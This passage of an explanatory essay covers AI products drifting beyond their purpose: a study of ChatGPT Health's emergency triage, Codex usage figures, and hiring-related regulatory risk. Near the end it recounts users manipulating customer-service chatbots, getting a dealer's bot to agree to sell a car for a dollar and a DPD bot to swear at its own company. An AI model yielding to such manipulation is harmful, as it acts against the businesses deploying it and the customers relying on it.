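OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after the FDA issued its guidance. The company promised to help people feel "more informed, prepared and confident navigating your health" (quoted by Fox News) and said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Makary had told Fox Business that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation, Gizmodo reported.

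Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai soon tested how well it judged urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study, published in Nature Medicine on 23 February, the first independent safety evaluation of the product. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 patient stories written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. They presented each story under 16 different conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three doctors independently sorted the cases into four levels, from non-urgent to emergency.

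ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency but badly on the highest and lowest. It recommended too little care in 52 percent of true emergencies and too much in 65 percent of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

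The 52 percent figure is less precise than 960 responses might suggest, because the responses cover 16 versions of each story. If a quarter of the stories were emergencies, for instance, the figure would rest on 15 medical situations. Written cases also differ from real conversations, in which a patient might add an important detail. The percentages also don't show whether people would have judged any better alone. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study in which ordinary language models also gave users the wrong level of urgency most of the time, so the health version may be no worse than they are. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author behind the 52 percent figure, still thinks "the need for these tools is real", given how hard it can be to see a doctor.

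OpenAI's statement about diagnosis and treatment appeared in its own news release, not in a reply to these findings, and would only partly answer them. Deciding whether to go to hospital is arguably part of "navigating your health", and a frightened person is likely to ask a health chatbot about it. ChatGPT Health gave advice on that decision, so the quality of the advice matters whether or not it legally counts as diagnosis.

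OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on a test of health tasks for clinicians, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's older general health test, the score barely improved, from 56.5 to 57.0, and OpenAI thinks that test is close to the limit of what it can usefully measure. Neither score shows whether newer models miss fewer emergencies.

The separate product for hospitals and clinics is growing too. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes agents, added in November 2026, that operate healthcare software. Much of their work may be paperwork, but the exemption for decision support assumes that a professional reviews a recommendation before anyone acts on it. An agent that can act needs some other arrangement to guarantee that review.

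### What the usage figures count

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that Codex had more than five million weekly users in June 2026. About 20 percent were "knowledge workers", such as marketers, designers and researchers, and a little over 5 percent used Codex for personal projects. Developers were still the largest group, but OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) announced that Codex was "no longer just a coding tool".

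MacStories had reported in April that, according to OpenAI, 50 percent of Codex users already gave it tasks other than coding. The two figures are compatible because the 20 percent figure sorts users by occupation, so it excludes a programmer who asks Codex to write a memo. Sorting by occupation can also overstate non-coding use, since 46 percent of the knowledge workers used Codex to write code in a given week.

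OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual users who aren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. That multiple alone doesn't show how many of these users there were, since it could describe a rise from 1,000 to 137,000 or from 5,000 to 685,000. The underlying paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), confirms that use grew fastest outside the original audience of software developers. It was written by OpenAI employees and academics, two of whom worked on it as paid contractors for the company.

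The best evidence that Codex use is moving away from code comes from OpenAI's staff, though they are not typical customers. Employees in business functions used Codex mostly for work other than engineering or coding, which made up a little over a quarter of the total. The company's lawyers and recruiters now produce more than 85 percent of their AI output with Codex.

The AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. OpenAI also names "hiring and interviewing" among the tasks that had recently grown by more than 40 percent among knowledge workers. It doesn't explain what the task involves, and drafting interview questions is very different from ranking candidates. But OpenAI can't easily claim it didn't foresee the use, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, publicity this broad could make hiring part of Codex's intended purpose unless OpenAI consistently excludes it.

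Anthropic's data is less helpful on this question. *Claude Cowork Comes to Mobile and Web* (Park, 2026), citing VentureBeat's account of the company's figures, reports that most Cowork users do work unrelated to coding. Anthropic built Cowork for such work, so they are using it as intended. The share of Claude Code sessions unrelated to software before Cowork existed would be more relevant, but Anthropic's launch post describes the shift to other kinds of work without giving a number.

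All of these figures come from companies that want to sell agents to more people and so have a reason to emphasise the range of uses. The figures are still fairly good evidence that the companies know people use agents outside programming, though they reveal little about how useful the agents are.

### Customer-service bots and products that stayed narrow

Users have also got customer-service bots to do things outside their stated purpose. In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, found that its sales assistant ran on ChatGPT. One got it to write computer code for a problem in fluid dynamics. Another persuaded it to agree to sell him a large car for a dollar, though he never received it. In January 2024, a customer of the delivery firm DPD in Britain, unable to find his parcel, got its chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how useless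 the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

The companies were embarrassed, but nobody was hurt. These bots failed in much the same way as the assistants that Lei and colleagues tested with disguised questions. They could do little damage because they could only produce text. An agent that could issue refunds or change delivery addresses would have given the same visitors more to exploit.

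People remember these incidents because they are funny, and Codex and Claude Code attract attention because they grew so fast. A transcription program that still only transcribes gets no headlines, so we can't use such cases to estimate how often narrow products outgrow their purpose. A fairer test would be to pick a few hundred products at launch, record what each was for, and check them again two years later. Coding agents would probably be among those that had expanded most, since few other products start with permission to run almost any program.

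Wider use doesn't necessarily bring greater danger. A million people making slides with Codex add little to the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity came from skills close to its original purpose. The change of use matters more for harm to individuals, because a model that writes good code may still be poor at assessing job applicants or chest pain. The access that came with office work affects both kinds of risk. An agent that can read someone's email, browse the web and act while its user is asleep gives attackers more ways in, and its mistakes have more time to spread before anyone notices.
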